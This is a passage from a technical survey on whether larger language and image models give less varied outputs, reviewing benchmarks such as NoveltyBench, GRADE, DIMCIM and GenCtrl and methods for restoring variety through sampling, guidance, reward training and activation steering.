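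A loss of entropy per token matters more for steering if it also makes the outputs more alike in meaning. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) finds that, in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, outputs with higher entropy per token tend to vary more in meaning, and that this relationship is nearly three times as strong after fine-tuning. The low entropy of the largest tuned Qwen models therefore probably reflects less variety in meaning as well as in wording, although the study doesn't compare models of different sizes.

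A larger model might still be easier to sample from if it reliably ranked good options above bad ones, because a sampler could then keep many options without letting in errors. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this on nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3. At a given point in a text, they tried many possible next tokens, let the model finish each version and had a judge model decide whether the result was valid. Larger models ranked the tokens slightly better overall. But when they set the cutoff so that 80% of the kept tokens were valid, it excluded most of the valid tokens, and the share it kept did not rise steadily with size. Each result averages only three positions and prompts, so small differences between sizes mean little.

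### NoveltyBench

The claim that larger assistants give less varied answers comes in large part from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of 1,100 prompts on which Zhang and colleagues compared 20 assistants. The researchers wrote 100 of the prompts, covering random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), factual questions with many right answers, creative writing and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected the ones that allow several good answers, and its choices matched the researchers' own on 85 of the 100 prompts they checked.

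Each assistant answered every prompt ten times at temperature 1. A classifier grouped equivalent answers, such as two stories with the same plot but different character names. It compared each new answer with a random member of every existing group and started a new group if none matched. The diversity score was the number of groups among the ten answers.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers, trained the classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100. It agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, though an appendix gives 71%. Errors of this size could inflate the score. If the classifier wrongly separated one equivalent pair in five, independently each time, it would sort ten identical answers into about two groups. The real effect must be smaller for nearly identical answers, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 1.76 groups. Still, a difference of a few tenths between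 two assistants isn't strong evidence that one gives more diverse answers.

A second score, utility, takes quality into account. It imagines a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability $p$. For $k$ answers,

$$\text{utility}=\frac{w_1n_1u_1+\dots+w_kn_ku_k}{w_1+\dots+w_k},\qquad w_i=p^{i-1}$$

where $w_i$ is the chance that the user gets as far as answer $i$, $n_i$ is 1 if that answer starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is its quality from 1 to 10, according to a reward model. The benchmark sets $p$ to 0.8. If an assistant gives the same answer ten times and its quality is 8, the utility is only 1.8. If the first two answers are different, both have a quality of 8 and the rest repeat them, the utility is 3.2. Ten different answers with a quality of 3 score 3.0.

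The table shows both scores for the two families with known sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
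| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Diversity falls steadily with size in Gemma 2, mostly between 2 and 9 billion parameters. In Llama it falls overall but rises slightly from 3 to 8 billion and more clearly from 70 to 405 billion. Both rises compare different versions of Llama. Within each version, the larger model gave fewer distinct answers (5.10 versus 6.74 in Llama 3.2, and 3.20 versus 5.24 in Llama 3.1). The rises could therefore come from changes in training between versions. Such changes could also explain the steepest drop, from the 8-billion Llama 3.1 to the 70-billion Llama 3.3.

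Other developers' models show no consistent trend. GPT-4o gave slightly more distinct answers than GPT-4o mini (2.88 vs. 2.65), while Gemini 2.0 Pro gave fewer than Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.25 vs. 2.81). All 20 models were assistants, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of size from the narrowing caused by post-training.

Some of the small models' variety is also of little use. The smallest Llama gave the most distinct answers of any model but had the lowest utility in its family. The 70-billion-parameter version had almost as low a utility, with far fewer distinct answers. Poor quality can't fully explain the small models' variety, because the smallest Gemma had both the most distinct answers and the highest utility in its family. Zhang and colleagues also varied the imagined user's patience. Larger models are better if the user reads only one answer, but their utility falls faster as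 the user reads more.

Two studies from 2026 support the suspicion that very small models look more varied than they are. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models in several languages. In 245 of 253 pairs, the two models' answers were more alike than two people's. All eight exceptions involved the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 or the 600-million-parameter Qwen3, whose answers outside English became incoherent. The study measures similarity between models rather than between repeated answers from one model, but incoherence would make answers look more varied on either measure.

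*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Llama and Qwen models on the 100 prompts that the NoveltyBench researchers wrote. Larger models gave better but less distinct answers. On a measure that combines quality and distinctness, the best models were medium-sized: the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. On simpler questions, most models did about equally well, apart from the smallest Qwen. The best size for sampling may therefore be intermediate and depend on how hard the prompt is to answer well.

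Zhang and colleagues also tried to get more variety from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Rewording the prompt for each answer or telling the model to give unique answers helped only slightly. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one, which the benchmark calls in-context regeneration, made eight answers from one model about as varied as answers from eight of the researchers. GPT-4o and Gemini also scored higher than the researchers on utility. These assistants could therefore produce more answers than they gave when sampled independently. The test included no small models, so it doesn't show whether the same request would remove the difference between sizes.

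### A million poems

Ten answers per prompt reveal little about what a model rarely produces. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had each of 19 models write one prompt per combination. Each of the 16 models then answered all 70,680 prompts.

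Larger models were not more repetitive when writing poems with the same form and topic. Repetition was measured as overlap, the share of distinct content words that two poems have in common. The two smallest Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had the highest overlap of all the models, at 0.148 each. OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters and OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion had the lowest, at 0.097 and 0.096.

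Larger models also used more rhymes. Among rhymes at most two lines apart, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 used 9,817 different pairs of rhyming words, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 used 20,077. Across the 16 models, the correlation between size and the number of rhyming words or pairs was between 0.72 and 0.77. This may be partly because larger models use more distinct words overall. When Matthews and Hamilton measured the share of a model's vocabulary that appeared in rhymes, the correlation fell to about 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant.

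Most of these rhymes are rare. The most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes each model used, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. This comparison is rough because the human collection has only 1,442 poems and a different mix of forms. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness, because the models can produce many rhymes but mostly use a few. Larger models therefore seem to have a larger producible set, but a user who draws ten poems will see little of it.

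This study is large but has limited relevance to best-of-N, because each model wrote only one poem per prompt. The poems on a given topic came from 19 differently worded prompts, so some of their variety comes from the prompts. The results can't show what happens when a program samples the same prompt repeatedly.

### Current models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured repeated draws from a fixed prompt in 105 models, including several released in September 2026. It asked each model 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", with instructions to answer in one word, and repeated each question eight times. It needs no classifier because it only checks whether the words match.

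Current frontier models give very few different answers. In eight attempts, GPT-6 Astra averaged about 1.6 different words and Claude Opus 5.5 about 1.4, where the minimum is 1. Their developers don't publish the models' sizes, so these figures can't show how size affects diversity. But the census also includes several families of open models whose names include their sizes.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Different answers in eight |
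|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 20, 120 | 2.6, 1.7 |
| Nemotron 3 | 30, 120, 550 | 2.8, 2.1, 1.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27, 2,400 | 2.1, 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9, 27, 122 | 1.9, 1.7, 1.8 |
| Granite 4.2 | 8, 30 | 2.1, 2.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 70, 405 | 1.8, 2.0 |
| Hermes 4 | 70, 405 | 5.7, 2.4 |

Diversity falls with size in four of these families and hardly changes in the other three. Any one family is weak evidence of a general pattern. Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 have models of the same two sizes, but the larger model is slightly more diverse in Hermes 3 and much less diverse in Hermes 4.

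Later training can matter as much as size. DeepSeek V3-0324 and DeepSeek V3.2 share a base model, but V3.2 had further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. V3-0324 averaged 2.1 different answers and V3.2 averaged 3.6, a bigger difference than for any family in the table except Hermes 4.

Some of the variation may also come from how companies run the models. Parikh requested temperature 1, but providers don't always follow such requests. When he repeated the census at temperature 0, 47 of the 105 models gave answers as varied as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. Reasoning before answering also made most models' answers more conventional. Parikh says he can't separate the effect of size from the effects of developer, release date or post-training with his selection of models.

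Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, also found that size was a poor guide to how concentrated a model's probabilities were. They asked eight assistants to write long lists of numbers with stated frequencies and recorded the probability of the likeliest token at each step. In four assistants, that probability was close to 1 for every number, even when the list was supposed to be almost evenly mixed. These were three models with seven or eight billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3, which is many times larger. The probabilities were less concentrated in Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, and Gemma 2, with 9 billion. Raising the temperature also had less effect on the first four models. The study doesn't compare different sizes from the same family, so it can't rule out an effect of size within a family.

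### Two sizes at each stage of training

The census also makes a closer comparison using two OLMo models whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. Parikh asked each checkpoint the same 96 questions 20 times and calculated the entropy of its answers in bits.

| Stage | OLMo 3, 7 billion | OLMo 3.1, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.04 | 3.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.87 | 1.35 |
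| DPO | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.43 | 1.09 |

The larger base model was slightly more varied than the smaller one, with 9.1 effective answers against 8.2. After all post-training, it was less varied, with 2.1 against 2.7. The order reversed during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages did not widen the gap. Springer and colleagues found the same pattern in stories, a very different task, using a different measure.

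This comparison covers only two models, from slightly different releases, so their post-training may have differed. Some of the base models' entropy probably comes from failures to answer the question. Yang and colleagues also found that, in OLMo 2, the larger model lost a smaller share of its branching factor than the smaller one.

Nobody has yet shown that size alone makes language models less varied. In Pythia, where models of every size were trained on the same data, the entropy lost as models grew seems to have been largely error. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models of three sizes with the same recipe, the models were about equally varied afterward, although the largest had only 2.5 billion parameters. The clearest declines in variety are in finished assistants, where post-training may have differed along with size. A user may still get less variety from the larger of two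 such assistants, whatever the cause.

### Diversity scores and steering

None of these measurements tests steering directly, because a diversity score doesn't take account of the user's goal. To test steering, researchers would have to set a goal, draw the same number of outputs from each model and check how close the best one came. In the OLMo comparison, for example, 57% of the final 32-billion model's answers matched the most common answer across the whole census, compared with 42% for the 7-billion model. The larger model is therefore better for a user who wants that answer, but probably worse if the user wants something else.

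Even NoveltyBench's utility score can rank two models in the wrong order for best-of-N. Suppose one model gives the same answer ten times, with a quality of 9, and another gives ten different answers, each with a quality of 4. The first model has a utility of 2.0 and the second 4.0. But a program that keeps only the best answer gets a 9 from the first model and a 4 from the second. The second model would be more useful if the user wanted something the reward model doesn't score, such as a particular theme, and one of its ten answers had it.

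## Whether diversity falls with size in image models

Image models of different sizes may also differ in their training, so comparing them by size has the same weakness as comparing finished language assistants by size. The best-known evidence that larger image models produce less varied images is GRADE, in which Rassin and colleagues tested twelve text-to-image models, all from 2024 or earlier.

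### How GRADE measures variety

GRADE examines how an image model fills in details that the prompt doesn't specify. A language model first writes six prompts about an everyday concept, such as a cookie. Three of the cookie prompts describe familiar settings, such as Christmas festivities, and three describe odd ones, such as a volcano crater. None mentions the cookie's shape. The image model then generates 100 images per prompt.

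The language model also writes questions about the concept, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", and lists the possible answers. GPT-4o then answers each question for every image. The score for a question is the normalized entropy of its answers across the images, which is the entropy divided by its maximum ($\log_2 m$ for $m$ possible answers). It is 0 if every image gives the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. Rassin and colleagues used 100 concepts with about four questions each, which gave 405 distributions of answers. Each of the twelve models generated 600 images per concept, for a total of 720,000 images across all models.

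They calculated each score both for the pooled images from all six prompts and for each prompt separately. The single-prompt score matters more for best-of-N, because the pooled score also includes variation that comes from changing the prompt.

The automatic answers seem reliable enough for this purpose. On 1,000 images, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human labellers 90.2% of the time. The score has a more basic limitation, which is that it treats all answers as equally desirable. Few users want a model to draw as many blue bananas as yellow ones, so a score of 1 isn't always the right target.

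### Scores and model size

The table lists the models from most to least varied at a single prompt.

| Model | Score at a single prompt | Score with six prompts pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| DeepFloyd-M | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| DeepFloyd-L | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| SDXL | 0.46 | 0.59 |
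| SDXL-LCM | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| SD-3 (2 billion parameters) | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Across the twelve models, the pooled score tends to fall as the denoiser, the network that removes the noise, gets larger. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is −0.70. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, is −0.84.

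The differences are large enough to affect sampling. For a question with two possible answers, a score of 0.54 means a split of about 88% to 12%, and a score of 0.32 means about 94% to 6%. Ten draws would include the rarer answer 72% of the time in the first case and 46% in the second. These are only illustrations, because scores for individual questions tend to cluster near 0 or 1. In SDXL, for instance, 99.6% of the detectives were men, so ten images would include a woman only about 4% of the time.

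Rassin and colleagues don't claim that size causes the fall, because the models differ in data and architecture as well. The twelve models also aren't independent, since they come from three families, and SDXL, SDXL-LCM and SDXL-Turbo share a backbone.

DeepFloyd comes closest to a clean comparison because it has three sizes in one family. The pooled score falls by 0.03 from the smallest model to the largest, and the difference between L and XL is not statistically significant. The single-prompt scores also fall by 0.03, and those differences are significant. Size may therefore have a small effect in this family, much smaller than the drop from 0.64 to 0.47 across the whole table.

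The larger drops in diversity don't follow model size very well. *Diversity Has Always Been There in Your Visual Autoregressive Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists SDXL at 2.6 billion parameters, which makes it larger than SD-3. But SD-3's pooled diversity score is 0.12 lower than SDXL's. FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion parameters, six times as many as SD-3, and the two have the same pooled score.

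Variety can fall without any increase in size. SDXL-Turbo is a distilled version of SDXL, trained to produce in a few steps what SDXL produces in many. Its single-prompt score is 0.36, compared with 0.46 for SDXL. SDXL-LCM, distilled by a different method, scores 0.45, so how much variety is lost depends on the distillation method.

Wang and colleagues also compared two sizes of Infinity, and the larger one did better. Infinity is a visual autoregressive model, which predicts a coarse version of the image and then adds progressively finer detail. The researchers generated one image for each of 30,000 captions and measured recall, the share of real photographs that fall within the range of the generated images. Recall was 0.316 for the 2-billion-parameter version and 0.451 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

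This result is limited evidence about sampling because it uses only one image per caption. A model can cover more of the real photographs by responding better to different captions, even if its images for any one caption are nearly identical. When Wang and colleagues generated thousands of images from two portrait prompts, recall was 0.003 for the smaller model and 0 for the larger. Both figures are too close to zero to show which model's images vary more for a fixed prompt.

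### Variety and following the prompt

Rassin and colleagues found an even stronger relationship between diversity and failure to follow the prompt. Models had higher diversity scores when more of their images fit none of the listed answers, with a Pearson correlation of 0.80 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94. They checked 115 of these images and found that 92 didn't contain the requested object.

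GRADE discards the unanswerable images before it calculates entropy, so a missing cookie doesn't directly raise the score for cookie shapes. The correlation suggests that models that depict the requested object more reliably also depict it more uniformly. But the newer models in this group tend to be larger, follow prompts more closely and produce less varied images, and twelve models aren't enough to separate these trends.

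Because of this trade-off, a low diversity score does not necessarily mean that a model is hard to steer. A model that draws round cookies by default may still reliably draw a star-shaped one when asked. This would fit the user study by Vafa and colleagues, in which larger image models were no harder to steer with prompts.

In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured default variety and the response to requests in the same models. They wrote 930 plain prompts about 30 everyday objects and 14,641 versions that added an attribute, such as a colour or a material. Another model estimated how likely each image was to show each attribute. An attribute's score $S$ is its average estimate minus the average for the other attributes of the same type. If a set of table images averages 0.9 for wood and 0.1 for other materials, wood scores 0.8.

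They then calculated two summary measures:

$$\text{Does-It}=1-\operatorname{mean}|S|,\qquad \text{Can-It}=\operatorname{mean}S_{\text{requested}}$$

The Does-It score uses the plain prompts and is high when no attribute dominates. The Can-It score uses the detailed prompts and is high when the requested attribute appears and competing attributes don't. Among widely used models from 1.5 billion to 8.1 billion parameters, Does-It scores fell with size and Can-It scores rose. The larger models gave less variety by default but were better at producing a particular variation on request.

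Part of this trade-off may come from the scoring. If a weak model draws a table so badly that no material is recognisable, every material gets a similar estimate, so the image counts as balanced on Does-It but as a failure on Can-It. The models also belong to different generations, with different architectures and training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size any better than GRADE does. The main analysis did use the same guidance strength for every model, which removes one difference between them.

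Teotia and colleagues also found exceptions, attributes that appear in response to plain prompts but rarely when the prompt requests them. For these attributes, sampling should work better than requesting them in the prompt. A user could leave the attribute out, generate several images and keep one that has it.

### Guidance and filtering

Guidance strength is a setting that makes an image model follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the sampler makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. If these are $g_c$ and $g_0$, it uses

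$$\lambda g_c+(1-\lambda)g_0$$

At $\lambda=1$, this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the sampler exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes.

An idealised version shows why this can reduce variety. Suppose the sampler drew whole images from the distribution that this combination implies. If $p(y\mid c)$ is the probability of an image with the prompt and $p(y)$ its probability without one, the guided probability would be

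$$q(y)\propto p(y\mid c)\left[\frac{p(y\mid c)}{p(y)}\right]^{\lambda-1}$$

Suppose a cookie prompt gives round cookies 80% of the time and stars 20%, and the prompt raises the probability of round cookies twice as much as that of stars. At $\lambda=3$, the ratio of round cookies to stars rises from 4 to $4\times2^2=16$, and stars fall to about 6%. Real samplers only approximate this distribution, because they apply the rule to noisy images at every step. Guidance favours the outputs whose probability the prompt raises most, which may not be the most common ones.

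GRADE ran each model with its default settings, so differences in guidance could explain some of the differences between models. In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this by varying the settings. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and SDXL-Turbo on how well images matched their prompts, how realistic they looked and how much they varied. To measure how much images from one prompt varied, they generated ten images for each of 5,000 captions and compared each caption's images in pairs.

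For each pair of goals, the best combinations of model and setting were those that no other combination beat on both. When variety was one of the goals, the two older models were usually among the best. SDXL was better for matching the prompt, and SDXL-Turbo for realism. Default guidance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the old and new models. All four models also trained on about 2 billion images each, though the developers may have selected or weighted the images differently.

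On photographs of everyday objects from six world regions, variety again fell in every region as the models advanced, and the oldest model was among the best options in each.

Of the settings tested, guidance and filtering had the strongest effects. Both improved realism and the match to the prompt but reduced variety. Filtering generates several images for a prompt and keeps those that an automatic scorer ranks highest, much like best-of-N. The selection causes this loss of variety, not a defect in the model. The loss matters to someone who wants a varied set of images, but not to someone who needs only the one that best fits the prompt.

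### Captions that leave details out

Rassin and colleagues trace low variety to the captions in the training data. People rarely write "yellow banana", because most bananas are yellow. A caption that just says "banana" therefore usually accompanies a picture of a yellow one, and the model learns that "banana" means a yellow banana.

The study tested this on three models whose training images come from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each of 50 combinations of concept and attribute, it used up to 150 captions that named the concept but neither stated nor implied the attribute. After the variety of the images originally paired with these captions was measured, each model generated 20 new images from each caption.

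The real images scored 0.64 or 0.65, and the generated ones scored between 0.62 and 0.68. The models also reproduced the mix of answers quite closely. On average, changing the answer for 10% to 13% of the generated images would make their mix match that of the training images. With prompts that didn't come from LAION, the figure rose to 17% or 18%.

Teotia and colleagues found something similar in a private model whose training data they knew. The correlation between variety in the training images and variety in the images generated from plain prompts was 0.85. In some cases, though, an attribute was more common in the training images but the generated images were no more varied.

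The captions are a good explanation for why the early models default to typical images, but not for why later models vary less. The caption test covered Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.4 and 2.1, which are among the most varied models in GRADE and about as varied as their training images. SD-3 and FLUX.1-dev score much lower, and Rassin and colleagues did not compare them with their training data. Those models may have learned from less varied images, or something later in their development may have reduced their diversity.

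### Reward training

One candidate is training on a reward, which can narrow image models much as it narrows language models. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, divide a model's images for a prompt into kinds that differ in composition, lighting or style. If kind $k$ has probability $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, and $\bar r$ is the average over all images, their simplified account of training is

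$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k(\bar r_k-\bar r)$$

The ratio between two kinds then grows as $e^{dt}$, where $d$ is the difference in their rewards. If two styles start out equally common and one scores 0.1 higher, it is 2.7 times as common at $t=10$ and 148 times as common at $t=50$. A slight difference in reward is enough to remove the lower-scoring style almost completely if training continues and nothing constrains the model.

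In this equation, two kinds with exactly equal rewards keep their proportions, whereas in Sinha and colleagues' equation for language models, the more common of two equally good answers becomes even more common. The difference may matter little for images, because a learned scorer with continuous scores will rarely produce an exact tie.

Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Liu and colleagues argue that the usual penalty acts at the wrong time. In their measurements, the first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66% of the variety among finished images. The usual penalty is weakest in those steps because it is divided by the variance of the noise, which is largest early on. Liu and colleagues removed this division and applied the penalty only to the first four steps.

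They also changed the reward by grouping similar images for the same prompt and giving each image a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, where $N$ is the total number of images and $n_k$ is the number in its group. With 16 images in groups of 12 and 4, an image in the smaller group gets a bonus about 1.7 times as large, so the model is more likely to keep producing rare kinds of images.

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, the two changes together made the average visual distance between images 14% to 19% higher than with ordinary reward training, and quality scores were no lower. Variety still fell during training, but more slowly. Each model's size stayed the same, so size can't explain this fall.

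The comparison exaggerates the new method's advantage over careful reward training, because the ordinary version had no penalty. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out because it slowed the improvement in quality. Their main results also omit the models' scores before reward training, so they don't show how much of the original variety the new method preserved.

### Restoring variety without retraining

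If a model can still produce varied images but no longer does, a program might recover that variety without changing the weights. Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, did this in FLUX.1-dev by generating eight images together and pushing their internal activations apart. The program edits the output of the second of the network's 57 blocks, only during the first fifth of the path from noise to image, which largely determines the layout. It then passes the edited activations through the same block again to bring them closer to values the network normally produces.

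Bhat and colleagues compared this with Group Inference, an existing method that changes nothing inside the model. It starts 128 candidates and uses two scoring models to choose eight that differ from one another and match the prompt.

*DiverseVAR* (Park, Phunyaphibarn and colleagues, 2025) added random noise to Infinity's numerical representation of the prompt early in generation. This made the images much more varied but often damaged them. To repair the damage, the program converted each partly finished image to a coarser version and continued from there without noise.

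The table shows the effective number of different images in a set, counting similar images as partly the same. The two studies use different set sizes and similarity measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a model.

| Model and method | Effective number of images | Prompt match or quality |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, ordinary draws (8 images) | 2.77 | 32.43 |
| FLUX.1-dev, activations pushed apart | 3.57 | 32.05 |
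| FLUX.1-dev, best 8 of 128 candidates | 3.61 | 32.37 |
| Infinity, ordinary draws (10 images) | 4.10 | 1.22 |
| Infinity, noise added to the prompt | 7.68 | 0.49 |
| Infinity, noise and repair | 6.07 | 1.08 |

Ordinary settings increased Infinity's diversity much less. In a separate test, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the effective number from 4.0 to 4.6 without reducing quality. At a temperature of 10, the effective number was only 5.0, and the quality score had fallen from 1.32 to −0.43. Raising the guidance strength from 2 to 9 lowered the effective number only from 4.0 to 3.8, so strong guidance doesn't seem to be the main reason for this model's uniformity.

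Wang and colleagues instead weakened the strongest patterns in Infinity's activations at two early stages. Recall rose from 0.316 to 0.385 in the 2-billion-parameter model and from 0.451 to 0.497 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Both models' scores fell by 0.03 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects in the right colours, numbers and positions. Even with this change, the smaller model had lower recall than the unmodified larger model.

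None of these methods changes the weights, so the networks evidently could still produce more varied images. But a user might not have found those images through ordinary sampling. Adding noise to the prompt or editing activations changes the distribution the model samples from, and some of the resulting images may have had almost no chance of appearing before.

Group Inference gives better evidence for best-of-N because it selects from ordinary draws. Its results show that FLUX.1-dev produces more varied images for a fixed prompt than a typical set of eight suggests. But doubling the pool from 64 to 128 candidates raised the effective number only from 3.37 to 3.61. Using 128 candidates took 4.55 seconds, compared with 1.70 seconds for pushing the activations apart.

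The methods in these studies reward images for differing from one another, not for matching what the user has in mind. A program could raise the effective number by varying backgrounds and camera angles while still showing every detective as a man. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their method may inherit such biases from the original model.

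## Whether prompts, sampling settings and activation steering recover missing outputs

An output that almost never appears in repeated samples from one prompt may still appear if the user changes the prompt, the sampling settings or the model's activations. If it does, lost diversity has made the output harder to obtain, but the model can still produce it. If no such change recovers the output, the model has lost it for practical purposes.

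FLUX.1-dev and Infinity could both produce more varied images than they did by default, but the methods that showed this only made the images differ from one another. A user who wants a particular output needs a control signal that leads to it, and has to be able to find the right setting.

### Reachable and controllable outputs

*GenCtrl*, which Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues developed at Apple, is a framework and software toolkit for testing whether a control signal can produce a requested range of outputs. It treats a conversation with a model as a system whose adjustable input is the user's prompts. From a given opening, the user sends prompts, and a program measures one property of each output, such as how formal a text is.

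The reachable set contains every value of a property that some sequence of prompts can produce from a given opening. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening. If a model can write an informal story after "Hi" but not after a polite greeting, informality is reachable from "Hi" but not controllable. The experiments relax these definitions by counting a value as controllable if it is reachable from at least 90% of openings, and as reached if an output lands within 0.1 of it on a scale from 0 to 1.

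Nobody can try every prompt, so the toolkit samples them. Suppose we divide the range into $K$ bins and want to find every bin that at least a share $p$ of the sampled prompts lead to. Any one such bin escapes $m$ independent samples with probability at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most $K(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, we need

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(\delta/K)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

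With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, this comes to 104 samples. The formula is conservative, since about 40 samples were enough in a test where it required 104. The toolkit then repeats the procedure from many openings and keeps only the values that turn up every time. If a value is reachable from fewer than 90% of openings, it has less than a 0.3% chance of turning up in all 57 of 57 openings.

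This is the best-of-N calculation with prompts in place of draws, and it has the same weakness. When the toolkit reports a value as unreachable, probably fewer than 5% of the sampled prompts lead to it, but an unusual prompt that nobody sampled might lead to it every time. The researchers also stress that the guarantee covers only the prompts, openings and measure chosen for the test.

### Formality and model size

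In the main test, language models had to write a story at a formality level picked at random between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored the result. If the level was wrong, the model received an automatic reply giving the level it had reached, the level the user wanted and whether the story was too formal or too informal. The model had up to five turns.

Three small models (SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 3 to 4 billion parameters) could not cover the whole range of formality without examples, and all of them tended to write too formally. When the first prompt included five example texts, at formality levels from 0% to 100%, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 covered the whole range within five turns, but SmolLM3 still didn't. A user who could supply examples could therefore get the levels that had seemed to be missing from Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

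The recorded conversations suggest that the examples helped by giving Qwen3 sentences to adapt. It usually took the example closest to the requested formality and changed a few words. When the target was 25.65%, it adapted the 25% example into a complaint about the weather that scored 12%, and after one correction it wrote another that scored 25.24%. When the target was 96.31%, corrections changed the wording but barely changed the formality. The model wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", changed the ending to "immediately" and then to "without delay", and finally went back to "at once". Every version scored between 99.6% and 99.7%, a miss too small to matter.

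The researchers also compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts without examples. The share of the formality range that they could control kept growing up to 14 billion parameters. The match between requested and actual formality improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and levelled off between 4 and 8 billion. Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average.

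That is a large error, since picking a level at random would miss by a third on average, and always writing at level 0.5 would miss by exactly 0.25. The larger models do respond to the request, because the levels they produce correlate with the requested levels. But measured by distance from the target, the user would do about as well with a model that ignored the number and always wrote moderately formal stories.

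The larger models can produce more of the range, but they don't reliably produce the level a user asks for. A program could still get closer to that level by trying different requests. If asking for 0.3 gives a story at 0.6, the program can ask for 0.1 or 0, score each story and keep the closest. This search can work even if a prompt always gives the same story, as it would have in the main experiments, where the models always chose the most likely token. When the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead, the broad pattern was the same, but the outputs matched the requests less closely.

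Springer and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models wrote less varied stories as they got larger. If the same is true of the Qwen models in this test, the larger ones were less varied at a fixed prompt and easier to control by changing the prompt. The two studies use different tasks and measures, so this is only suggestive.

Size also helped on two other tasks, writing a string of one to ten characters and writing a sentence with a given average word length. But a model's success on one task was a poor predictor of its success on another. With five examples, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 always gave an odd or even number as requested, yet it could control only 7% of the range of average word lengths, compared with 61% for Gemma 3. Qwen3 tended to fall back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat" even when the prompt changed, so neither resampling nor prompting would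 have helped much.

### Object counts and saturation in images

For image models, the researchers requested between zero and 20 objects of one kind on a white background, for each of 80 kinds, and used an object detector to count them. The best model, FLUX-s, was off by 3.52 objects for the median kind, whereas always drawing ten objects would be off by 5.2 on average. The correlation between its counts and the requested counts was above 0.9. A user who asks for twelve apples can therefore get roughly that many, but will probably have to generate several images and count the apples to get exactly twelve.

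The image models were worse at putting an object in a named part of the picture, and tended to put it in the centre. FLUX-s and SDXL produced images at every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1. *GenCtrl* calls saturation uncontrollable in its main text, but in an appendix it describes these two models as controllable in theory. Both descriptions make sense, because the models can produce any level of saturation but the number in the prompt has almost no influence on which level they produce. Sampling works better than prompting here, because a program can generate many images, measure their saturation and keep the one closest to the requested level. It would be more sensible, though, to adjust the saturation of a finished image.

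### Why a higher temperature often fails

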